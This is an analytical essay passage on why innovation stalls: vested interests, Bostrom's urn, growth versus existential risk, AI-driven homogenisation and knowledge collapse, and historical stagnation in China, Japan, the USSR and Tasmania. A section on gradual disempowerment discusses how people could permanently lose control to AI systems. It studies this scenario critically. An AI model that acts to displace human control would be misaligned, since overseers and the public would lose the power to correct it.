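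Voters and interest groups can block innovation even without a ruler. *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models an economy in which people vote on whether to permit new technologies. People who built their careers on the current technology lose when a better one arrives, so they use their political influence to have it banned. Innovation resumes only as they leave the economy, and the new innovators later oppose the technology that would replace theirs, which produces a long cycle of stagnation and growth. In a related model by Benjamin Bridgman, Igor Livshits and James MacGee (2004), skilled workers lobby for protection from better technologies, which lowers the level of output per person and produces cycles in productivity growth.

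Acemoglu and Robinson object to explanations of this kind because a group strong enough to ban a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the people who gain from it. In their view, people block technology when they expect to lose political power along with their income. The objection is more convincing when the group is a small elite than when it is millions of voters who may not trust a future government to compensate them.

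If vested interests are blocking innovation, a central ruler who profits from growth could help by overruling them. But in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model, the cycle of stagnation and growth continues only because incumbents eventually leave. Immortal rulers, or AI systems that never retired, could make the stagnant phase last indefinitely.

### The case for control

Some inventions may deserve to be blocked. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear weapon from a battery, some metal and some glass. Real nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but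 this was lucky, because nobody knew they would until the physics had been done.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if invention continues, civilisation will at some point reach capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no global authority can solve the worst problems of cooperation, and some people would cause mass destruction if they could. The general remedies are extremely effective policing and effective global governance. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and recognises that the same powers could support a lasting tyranny.

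Bostrom's urn argument reverses the case for independent trials. The worst of a hundred trials is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations below the mean. That hardly matters when a failed design only wastes money, but it matters more than anything else when one failure can kill everyone. If a hundred laboratories each have a 1% chance of causing such a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A central body running the same hundred experiments would face the same odds, so the benefit comes from screening experiments, not from central ownership. Bostrom's argument supports watching a great many people, since any of them might build a catastrophic weapon, but it doesn't support prescribing how they farm, trade or write software.

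China offers some evidence that political control and innovation can reinforce each other. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition there, using about three million government procurement contracts and more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. It appears to have helped them suppress protest, because weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of it. The firms that won contracts produced about 49% more software products in the two years afterwards than before, including products for commercial customers.

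This is good evidence that a government can pursue control and get innovation as a by-product. But facial recognition is a technology that an insecure government would want, because it adds to the ruler's advantage (γ is less than one, in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms). The study counts software products without measuring their value, and it can't show which inventions the same government discouraged. The firms also had competitors at home and abroad, which they would not have under a single world planner. Frey adds that China's most innovative firms tend to be those without strong political connections, such as the AI company DeepSeek, and that weak legal protection leaves them exposed when political priorities change.

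A government might also try to make the world safer by slowing technology down. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show how this could backfire. In the simplest version of their model, the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation depends on the level of technology, A. If that risk is δ(A), the total risk that builds up as technology advances from one level to another is

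∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the accumulated risk, because civilisation spends half as long at each level of technology.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year until productivity reaches eight times today's level, and zero after that. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 105 years and the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. At 0.5% growth, it lasts 417 years and the chance is 34%. If growth stopped before productivity reached that level, catastrophe would eventually become almost certain.

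Aschenbrenner and Trammell add that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. This depends on governments responding sensibly. The argument is also weaker if the danger comes from inventing itself, with each new technology carrying a single risk when it is first tested. Going slowly then only spreads the same total risk over more years, unless haste makes developers careless, in which case going slowly lowers the total.

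In the model, a central regime that halves the rate of growth doubles the time spent at each level of technology, so its policing has to cut the yearly risk by more than half to make civilisation safer overall. Effective control of a few dangerous technologies might well achieve this, but stopping all research without removing the existing dangers would not.

### Growth under locked-in rule

Suppose a world government fixed its own constitution, policed a short list of weapons and otherwise left people free to trade and experiment. Most of Hayek's objection would not apply to it, and there would still be many independent trials. A government that directed all investment would face both Hayek's objection and a shortage of independent trials, though AI might reduce these problems. The two governments could be equally permanent, because rulers can lock in their power and values without running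 every business.

Growth may continue even if research is badly managed. In Jones's model, less efficient research lowers the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If central control permanently made research 84% less productive, as in the example with a single trial a year, technology would eventually be at about 55% of the level it would otherwise have reached, assuming Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1. It would then grow at the same rate as before. People would be much poorer than they could have been, but their incomes could still rise for as long as research effort kept growing.

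Stagnation is more likely if rulers ban research because they fear losing power or want to protect their values from new ideas. They could ban only some research, for instance by outlawing private encryption and rival AI systems while paying for better batteries and medicines. How much this slowed growth would depend on whether anything essential to growth relied on what they had banned. If other research needed general-purpose AI, restricting AI could create a weak link that slowed progress in every field. A regime that couldn't predict which inventions would threaten it would have reason to ban more widely, and those wider bans could harm growth more than its planning did.

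## How everyday AI use could narrow what people think

Even if no regime deliberately uses AI to preserve its values, beliefs might become fixed by accident through millions of ordinary conversations with chatbots. Companies train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on text that people have written and on people's ratings of the models' answers. Users repeat some of those answers in their own writing, which companies then use to train the next version.

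People can feed this loop without copying AI-written text. In an example from *RAG Collapse* (2026), a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. The article spreads the chatbot's choices, but AI-text detectors wouldn't flag it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) gives the most direct account of how such a loop could entrench a false belief. It defines "lock-in" as a belief becoming dominant and opposing evidence hardly being able to shift it. This is a much weaker condition than value lock-in, which has to last for millions of years.

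In one formal model, a chatbot and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the chatbot's latest estimate. That estimate pools everyone's beliefs, so it already reflects each person's own measurements. Because people treat it as independent evidence, they count those measurements twice and become too confident. Their overconfidence then feeds into the chatbot's next estimate, which passes it back to them.

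Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. A trip from the people to the chatbot and back multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, each echo is weaker than the last, and new measurements eventually correct any error. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements outweigh all the later ones. Qiu and colleagues simulated the equations 15 times at each setting. The runs approached the truth when the left-hand side was 0.9, but every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

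With 100 people, beliefs lock in if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, which makes this threshold harder to reach. If the chatbot treated the whole public as a single source, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and beliefs would lock in only if λ₂ > 1, meaning that people trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

A "false" belief in this model may also be nearly right, because the theorem rules out only convergence on the exact truth. If 100 people make independent errors and their shared belief stops changing after one round, it will be off by roughly a tenth of one person's typical error. A large error is much more likely if most people start with the same mistake, or if the facts change later, because new evidence would barely change the belief.

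Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinions and sent them a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on whether people should remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring earlier.

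The language model's own leanings probably caused that shift to one side. The formal model doesn't explain it, because the final belief in that model is a weighted average of what people observed, which would normally stay near the middle if they started evenly divided. The simulated people were also told to consult the authority and received no new evidence about the topic, so the result shows how the loop might work but is little evidence of how often it happens.

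### A year of ChatGPT conversations

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues studied WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged them in a tree that branches from broad concepts to specific ones. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

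To measure diversity, Qiu and colleagues pick two of the users' concepts at random and find the smallest branch that contains both. If b is that branch's share of the whole tree and T is the size of the tree, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of 1/b) / log T

The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The stronger result is that diversity turned downwards at all three dates with enough data when the website switched to a newer version of either model. Each change in the trend was statistically significant. Most other influences, such as changes in who uses the site, should act gradually, so these sudden changes suggest that the new versions were responsible.

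Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for the date, language and other differences. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, the p-value was 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

None of this establishes that a feedback loop caused the fall. Versions differ in style and ability as well as in training data, so people might ask a new one different questions even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. With only three switches, unrelated events could also have affected the results. The data record only what people typed, and someone who asks about fewer moral questions may not have changed their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why diversity dropped, and propose experiments in which a browser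 extension alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users.

### Similar prose and new combinations

There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found that style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. College application essays written by AI varied less within each social group and sounded more like those of affluent applicants. Language models predict likely words, which favours common phrasing, and training them on people's ratings narrows their style further.

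The case that AI also makes people reason more alike is weaker. Sourati and colleagues suggest that AI's step-by-step explanations may discourage intuitive or associative thinking. This is plausible, but such an effect is harder to measure than a change in vocabulary. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments in which writing or talking with a language model changed people's opinions, but such changes could bring people's views closer together or push them further apart. People can also write alike while holding different views. For example, two people could use the same chatbot to write almost identical letters supporting opposing candidates.

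More uniform writing might even help new ideas form. Ghafouri (2025) argues in *The Variance Paradox* that AI reduces variety within each field but translates specialist ideas into a common language that people in other fields can use. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that a promising compound resembles one that AI suggested for cancer. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will first fall and then recover as people combine ideas from different fields, provided they treat AI's answers as raw material instead of accepting them passively.

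An example shows why this could work. Ten isolated fields with 100 ideas each contain 49,500 possible pairs of ideas within fields. If AI removed a fifth of the ideas but let people combine any of the remaining 800, including across fields, they could form 319,600 pairs. Most pairs would be useless, and the missing ideas might have been the best ones. Ghafouri offers a framework without new data, so the recovery is still a prediction.

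Research on science supports the first half of that prediction. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines 41.3 million natural science papers, now spanning 1980 to 2025, and identifies 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Follow-on engagement between scientists was also 22% lower.

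These figures compare two groups of papers, so they don't show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. If AI papers add to other research without replacing it, the total range of topics could still grow. Most of the AI papers used older methods than today's language models. Hao and colleagues found that AI work clusters where data are plentiful, which suggests a different cause from the feedback loop in chatbots. New data could open up neglected topics. But scientists benefit greatly from using AI in their own work, so they may keep crowding into the same areas even if each would like science to be broader.

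### Losing knowledge that people have stopped producing

Narrower research could matter more if society also forgot what it once knew. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) warns that language models favour ideas near the centre of what people have written, and that relying on them repeatedly could make rarer ideas disappear from public knowledge. *How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* describes Peterson's model, in which people decide whether exploring new ideas is worth the effort. Public knowledge in the model comes from the 100 most recent contributions, so a rare idea disappears unless somebody keeps contributing it.

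The loss can build up quickly. Suppose views follow a bell curve and each generation learns only those within two standard deviations of the average. If the remaining views form a new, narrower bell curve each time, their spread shrinks by 12% per generation and by 72% after ten generations.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine whether people would stop producing knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People learn both by studying a case, and the general knowledge they gain helps everyone. If AI gives good advice on each case, people study less, and general knowledge goes out of date faster than they renew it.

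Let X be the stock of general knowledge, E people's total effort, c what each unit of effort adds, and d how fast the world changes. Then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + cE) + d

When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, keeping it constant takes effort proportional to X². People choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε measures how strongly effort responds to its reward. If ε is above 4, the effort people choose falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to nothing. A larger stock can survive only while AI's advice stays below a certain accuracy. If ε is below 4, better AI still reduces general knowledge, but a small stock doesn't shrink to nothing.

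An ε of 4 means that halving the reward cuts effort to a sixteenth of its previous level, which is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that rules such as minimum years of medical training make effort less responsive. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) also stresses that collapse happens only under certain conditions, a point that summaries of the model often leave out.

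The model's result also depends on the assumption that everyone is alike. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations and no differences in what people enjoy or value. Under the model's own equation, X would not reach zero if even a few people kept studying out of curiosity. AI can also add general knowledge, for instance by helping scientists design proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues find that if AI generates useful data, some general knowledge survives even when people make no effort.

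The paper cites evidence that people post less on the programming site Stack Overflow since they began asking AI for help, and that Wikipedia has lost readers and contributions on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This fits the first step of the argument, though a drop in public discussion doesn't show that general knowledge has declined. The model also implies that moderately accurate AI is better for people in the long run than extremely accurate AI. The MIT Stone Center concludes that rebuilding lost knowledge would require a temporary ban on AI agents, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. That is a drastic remedy to base on an untested model. A collapse of general knowledge would cause stagnation, but it wouldn't lock in anyone's values.

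The number of AI systems, and how often companies retrain them, may be easier to change. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), people learn from their neighbours and from an AI system that averages everyone's views. If the system updates too quickly on beliefs it has already influenced, no way of weighting people's views reliably improves on having no AI. Slower updating makes reliable improvement possible. Several local or specialised systems always help in the model because they preserve independent views, and replacing them with one global system makes people less accurate on at least one topic.

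### Why fashions pass

Fashions in clothes, music and academic theory also make people more alike for a while. They pass because people get bored, want to stand out, or can profit by offering something different. People could react to AI in the same way. If newcomers and dissenters in the bell-curve example restore variation equal to 5% of the original variance in each generation, the spread stops shrinking at about 47% of its original size. It grows again if people stop relying on AI.

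A narrower range of views would become locked in only if something also stopped new or forgotten ideas from spreading. Chatbots could contribute by giving everyone the same default answers, particularly if people stopped checking those answers against other evidence. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that a few dominant language models could influence which subjects people discuss. But rival companies have a reason to offer something different, users can ask for opposing views, and libraries preserve older ones. The narrowing could be temporary as long as people can find alternatives and act on them.

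### When institutions no longer need people

Even if people still disagreed with one another, they might lose the power to act on a change of mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a coup or an AI system that seeks power. According to the paper, institutions serve people fairly well today because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. As AI takes over these roles, firms and governments would lose much of their reason to respond to what people want.

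Each decision to hand work to AI could look sensible at the time. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster rival, and a government that does the same may fall behind other countries. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people in the milder case to live comfortably while their influence fades. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to meet their basic needs.

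The evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes mainly from countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments need little tax revenue and tend to be less answerable to citizens. Yet Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work, but politicians still compete for their votes. These examples suggest that people can keep established rights after their economic usefulness declines. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners' votes count partly because other people would resist a stolen election, so neither example can show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

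Voters could probably reverse much of this process if they acted early. A gradual change leaves time for many elections, and people who had lost their jobs would have a strong reason to vote for a share of AI's profits or for human control of the police. Essential tasks that AI can't do would give them more time. International competition is the main obstacle, because a country that kept people in charge might grow more slowly or have a weaker army. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against new rules. Voters might therefore need international agreements as well as new laws at home, and they would need both before AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who carry out election results.

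Owners would keep their power for longer. If AI systems do as their owners say, shareholders who delegate every decision can still collect the profits and order a change of course. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient AI isn't enough, because owners who put human interests first would lose out to competitors. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One spends half of its return and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the second group owns about ten times as much as the first, and the economy mostly serves that group's plans for further growth. Taxes could prevent this, but a government would have little reason to impose them unless it still answered to voters.

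If people permanently lost control to AI systems, rule by AI would be locked in, even if those systems kept changing their own values.

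## Societies that stopped innovating

There has never been a permanent world government, but there have been many societies where innovation slowed or where people gave up a technique they had once used. Four well-known cases are China after the Song dynasty, where incomes stopped rising; Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, where gunsmiths stopped improving guns; the Soviet Union after about 1960, where growth faded over two decades; and Tasmania before British settlement, where people stopped making certain tools. Historians disagree about the causes in all four cases, and for Japan and Tasmania they also disagree about whether the usual story is true.

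### China after the Song dynasty

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), Chinese craftsmen printed with movable type, sailors steered by compass, and armies used gunpowder. The historian Mark Elvin regards the period as the peak of China's economic and technological development, as Hymes notes in *Song China 960–1279*.

Income estimates show a similar pattern. Broadberry, Guan and Li's *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* finds that China had the world's highest living standards in the first half of the Song dynasty but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. They also find that Britain was poorer than China around 1090 but had caught up by 1400, in a passage quoted in Batson's *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing* (2017).

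Chinese income per person then stayed fairly high under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and fell under the Qing (1644–1912). In an early version of the estimates, it fell from about $1,100 in 1700 to $600 in 1850 at 1990 prices, or 0.4% a year. The population roughly tripled over the same period, so total output still rose by more than half. These figures are rough, and Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) later cut their estimates for the Ming period by an average of 13.8%.

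Elvin's explanation is the "high-level equilibrium trap", which a critical essay, *The High-level Equilibrium Trap*, sets out. Farmland is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Farmers can still raise output by combining known methods better, for instance by using more suitable amounts of fertiliser, tools and labour. Each improvement creates a surplus, but population growth then uses it up, as in Malthus's account. Eventually farmers are using known methods as well as possible, the land can feed no more people, and no surplus is left to invest in new methods. Kremer's model avoids the trap because a larger population also invents more.

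Elvin adds that workers were so plentiful, and their labour so cheap, that labour-saving machines were rarely worth buying. China's markets were also so large and efficient that traditional producers could meet most new demand, so demand had to change much more than in eighteenth-century Britain to make an invention profitable.

The trap theory has a serious weakness because it treats farmers' methods as fixed and so can't explain why nobody invented better ones. A new seed or pump would have raised the limit, and neither had to be expensive or replace any workers. Elvin himself lists new fertilisers, hothouses and spectacles among the improvements of this period, so invention had not stopped altogether.

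The economist Kang Chao also doubted that the surplus could disappear. The whole population can live at bare subsistence only if it shares the harvest equally. If landlords hire workers instead, they stop hiring when an extra worker would add less to the harvest than that worker needs to survive. Suppose the harvest rises in proportion to L^b, where L is the number of workers and b is less than one. An extra worker then adds b times what the average worker produces, so hiring stops when the workers' subsistence takes up a share b of the harvest, leaving 1 − b as surplus. If b is 0.7, the surplus is 30%, which happens to match Victor Lippit's estimate of the potential surplus in the traditional Chinese countryside. Most of that surplus went to landlords, moneylenders and the state, and the trap doesn't explain why they didn't invest it in better farming.

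The timing is also hard to reconcile with Elvin's reasoning, by which more farmland per person should have postponed the trap. *Why Was China Trapped in an Agrarian Society?* argues that farmland per person increased considerably after the Song, yet towns shrank, foreign trade withered and technology stagnated.

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, puts more weight on government and ideas. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he argued that the Chinese state had once done much to develop and spread new techniques, and that no other institution took over when it lost interest. His later work stresses the competition between thinkers that Europe had and China lacked. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) summarises one version of this argument, in which China selected its officials through examinations on the Confucian classics, and these could produce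 good administrators for a farming society but not a scientific revolution.

Kenneth Pomeranz thinks these explanations place the cause too early. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), he compares England with the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China. According to *Development or Involution in Eighteenth-Century Britain and China?* (2010), a review that disputes his case, he finds that farming, industry and incomes in the two regions were comparable until after 1800. He argues that Britain then pulled ahead because it had accessible coal and could draw on American land, worked largely by enslaved people. On this view, a country without these advantages would have run short of fuel and farmland, however good its institutions were.

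The income estimates count against Pomeranz's date for when Europe pulled ahead of China. Broadberry and colleagues conclude that by 1750 the gap between China and the leading European economies was so wide that even China's richest region was behind. But coal and colonies could still explain why Britain kept growing. Mokyr's account fits the slowdown in invention after the Song better than the other two, because it doesn't depend on when population pressure became severe. It is also the hardest to test, since nobody has a measure of how freely Chinese scholars could compete.

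Chinese incomes showed no lasting rise for at least seven centuries. Foreign military force pushed China to adopt industrial technology. After Britain won the First Opium War in 1842 and another war followed, Chinese officials began building Western-style arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s. This outside pressure did not produce a quick recovery, and rapid, sustained income growth came only after the reforms of 1978.

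### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and gunners helped the warlord Oda Nobunaga win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. The Tokugawa family became shoguns (military rulers) in 1603 and largely ended the wars, and gun production then fell.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan had deliberately gone back to the sword. Guns let a peasant with little training kill a samurai, and the samurai were a large and powerful class for whom swords had great symbolic value. The government restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths and ordered fewer guns over time. Japan could do this safely because it was difficult to invade. Perrin's version fits the theory that rulers block a technology when it threatens their advantage.

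Later historians reject much of this account. David Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, describes a countryside with many guns, which farmers used to drive boar and deer from their crops. The authorities registered and regulated these guns but did not try to remove them all, and lords kept guns in their armouries. Japan therefore never gave up firearms, although it stopped improving them. Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, more than a hundred years after European armies had changed to flintlocks.

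Peace may explain why Tokugawa Japan made little progress in firearms as well as any policy does. The last major battle was the defeat of the Shimabara rebellion in 1638, and for two centuries afterwards nobody had much reason to pay for a better gun. European states fought one another constantly, and a state that fell behind could lose territory. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Tokugawa victory brought both the peace and the restrictions.

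Although one technology stood still under the Tokugawa, others advanced, and crafts, commerce and schooling expanded. Income per person seems to have risen slowly, by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year.

Influence from abroad ended Japan's stagnation, starting before the American fleet arrived in 1853. Dutch traders in Nagasaki brought news of China's defeat in the Opium War. A Japanese gunnery expert demonstrated Western artillery to the government in 1841, and the domain of Saga built a modern furnace for casting cannon in 1850. Within a few decades of 1853, Japan had a modern army, and it defeated Russia in 1905. Japan could catch up after two centuries without progress because it had skilled metalworkers and could copy what other countries had invented.

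### The Soviet Union after 1960

The Soviet slowdown is by far the best measured of the four cases. This table shows average annual growth in percent, based on figures from *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001).

| Period | Output | Labour | Capital | Productivity (TFP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 1.5 |
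| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6.3 | −0.5 |

Until about 1970, the Soviet Union grew faster than almost every country that had been equally poor in 1928, except Japan. The state achieved this by investing heavily in industry and moving underemployed farm workers into factories. Growth then slowed, even though the capital stock kept growing by more than 6% a year. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) find that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment in equipment and education.

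They blame a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between machines and workers, of about 0.4, which means that a factory with too few workers gains little from another machine. The figures in the table imply that capital per worker quadrupled between 1950 and 1970. When σ is below one, capital's weight in production relative to labour's falls as capital per worker rises. Here it falls by a factor of 4^((1−σ)/σ), which is 8 when σ is 0.4. If capital's weight was two thirds in 1950, it would have been a fifth by 1970. Capital growth of 8% a year would have added 5.3 percentage points to annual output growth in 1950 and 1.6 points in 1970. On this account, productivity kept improving at much the same rate, but the state kept adding machines without enough workers to operate them.

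The result depends on the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, which later work has put in doubt. Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a statistical error that changes the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but still found low substitution with a modified model. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, reports that Beare's correction raises σ from 0.37 to 0.75, with much wider margins of error. In the corrected estimates he reports, annual technical progress falls from 2.9% in the 1950s to about −0.1% in the 1980s. Progress also declines sharply in Easterly and Fischer's modified model. At a σ of 0.75, capital's weight in the example above would have fallen only from 67% to 56%, so slower technical progress would have to explain much more of the slowdown.

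Allen doubts the low elasticity for a different reason. Japan also had a very high investment rate, and its income per person rose by 5.9% a year between 1950 and 1989, against 2.4% in the Soviet Union. The machines themselves are unlikely to explain why replacing workers with them would have been so much easier in Japan. Allen argues that Soviet planners wasted the investment, so the statistics make it look as though extra capital couldn't raise output.

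Planners wasted investment in two main ways. From the 1960s, they spent more on re-equipping old factories and less on building new ones. In steel, adding capacity to an old plant cost 55% more than building it on a new site, and re-equipped plants often took on more workers instead of fewer. Planners also spent heavily on Siberian mines and oil fields as the easier deposits further west ran out. Between 1975 and 1985, the coal industry's capital rose by 62% and its workforce by a quarter, but its output rose by only 4%.

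The arms race did further damage by taking researchers and engineers away from civilian industry. Annual growth fell by 3.2 percentage points between the 1960s and the early 1980s. Slower productivity growth accounted for 2 of those points, which is the most the arms race could explain. The arms race may also explain why productivity growth stopped around 1970. Managers' output bonuses can't easily explain that timing because they had existed for decades, though critics of Soviet planning often say that managers avoided new methods because any disruption put their bonuses at risk.

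Allen's industry figures are more persuasive than an estimate of σ that moves from 0.4 to 0.75 when the statistics change. They show where the money went, and that the worst results came in industries with particular problems. He also places much of the blame on central control. Managers followed the plan, but the plan was wrong. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, he calls the result a "failure of imagination at the top". A private steel company that made the same mistake would have lost money to its rivals, but the planners' mistake affected every steelworks in the country.

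The slowdown lasted about twenty years, until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Military competition and the West's visible wealth had helped persuade Soviet leaders to attempt reform. After the dissolution, Russian output fell for most of the 1990s.

### Catching up and finding something new

*How Progress Ends* (Frey, 2025) treats the Soviet Union as an example of a general pattern, in which decentralised systems are better at exploring new technologies and bureaucracies at spreading known ones. A country that is behind can grow quickly under central direction because its planners can copy what worked elsewhere. As it nears the frontier, they have little left to copy, and growth stalls unless the country changes its institutions. That is difficult because the old institutions have powerful defenders and a record of success.

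Frey's example from computing is Zelenograd, a city near Moscow that the Soviet government built to rival Silicon Valley. It had talented scientists, but officials in Moscow directed all the work. In Silicon Valley, engineers left one company to start another, and many firms tried different ideas at once.

This pattern can also occur without a dictator. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, thanks to close cooperation between manufacturers and suppliers. About two thirds of Japanese research went into better ways of making things. Frey argues that the same close ties kept out new firms when software became more important than hardware. The American government, meanwhile, had made IBM sell software separately from its computers and had broken up the telephone company AT&T. In Western Europe, growth slowed from the 1970s once firms had adopted most of America's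 mass-production methods.

The theory fits Japan and Western Europe better than it fits the Soviet Union. Soviet income per person in 1989 was only about 40% of Japan's, so the country stalled long before it ran out of foreign technology to copy. Its most serious failures were in coal, oil and steel, where the best methods were well known. Besides being bad at invention, Soviet planners seem to have become bad at catching up.

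Frey's theory is also hard to test, because anyone can say after a stall that a country failed to adapt. To test it, one would have to identify countries whose institutions no longer suited their technology before growth slowed, and then count how many stalled. Japan's slowdown after 1990 also followed a financial crash and coincided with an ageing population. *No guide for the future*, a review from the European think tank FEPS, objects that Frey says too little about exploitation, including slavery, in his account of progress. Frey is probably right that growth near the frontier needs more independent experiments than catching up does, but his claim that stagnation inevitably follows a failure to adapt is too strong.

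### Lost techniques in Tasmania

Tasmania had no bureaucracy. Rising seas isolated the island around 10,000 BC, and its people had no outside contact until European ships arrived. The Europeans described only a couple of dozen kinds of tool. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones dug at Rocky Cape, on the north-west coast, and found that earlier Tasmanians had used bone points and eaten a lot of fish. Both disappear from the site by about 3,500 years ago, roughly 8,000 years after isolation began.

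Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this as a result of having too few people to learn from. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners vary, and a few do better than their teacher. If β measures how much they vary and N is the number of learners, the highest skill in the population changes each generation by

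β(0.577 + ln N) − α

A larger population is more likely to include an exceptional learner, so it can maintain harder skills. A skill declines if the population, N, is below e^(α/β − 0.577). With illustrative numbers, maintaining a simple skill for which α is five times β takes about 83 people, while a difficult one for which α is nine times β takes about 4,500. Tasmania probably had about 1,200 to 5,000 people at European contact, so its people could have kept simple skills indefinitely while slowly losing difficult ones.

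Critics question both the model and the facts. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that the number and complexity of people's tools depend mainly on their environment and way of life. Tests of the link between population and tools have given mixed results. The model assumes that everyone on the island could find and learn from the single best toolmaker, which is unlikely for scattered bands.

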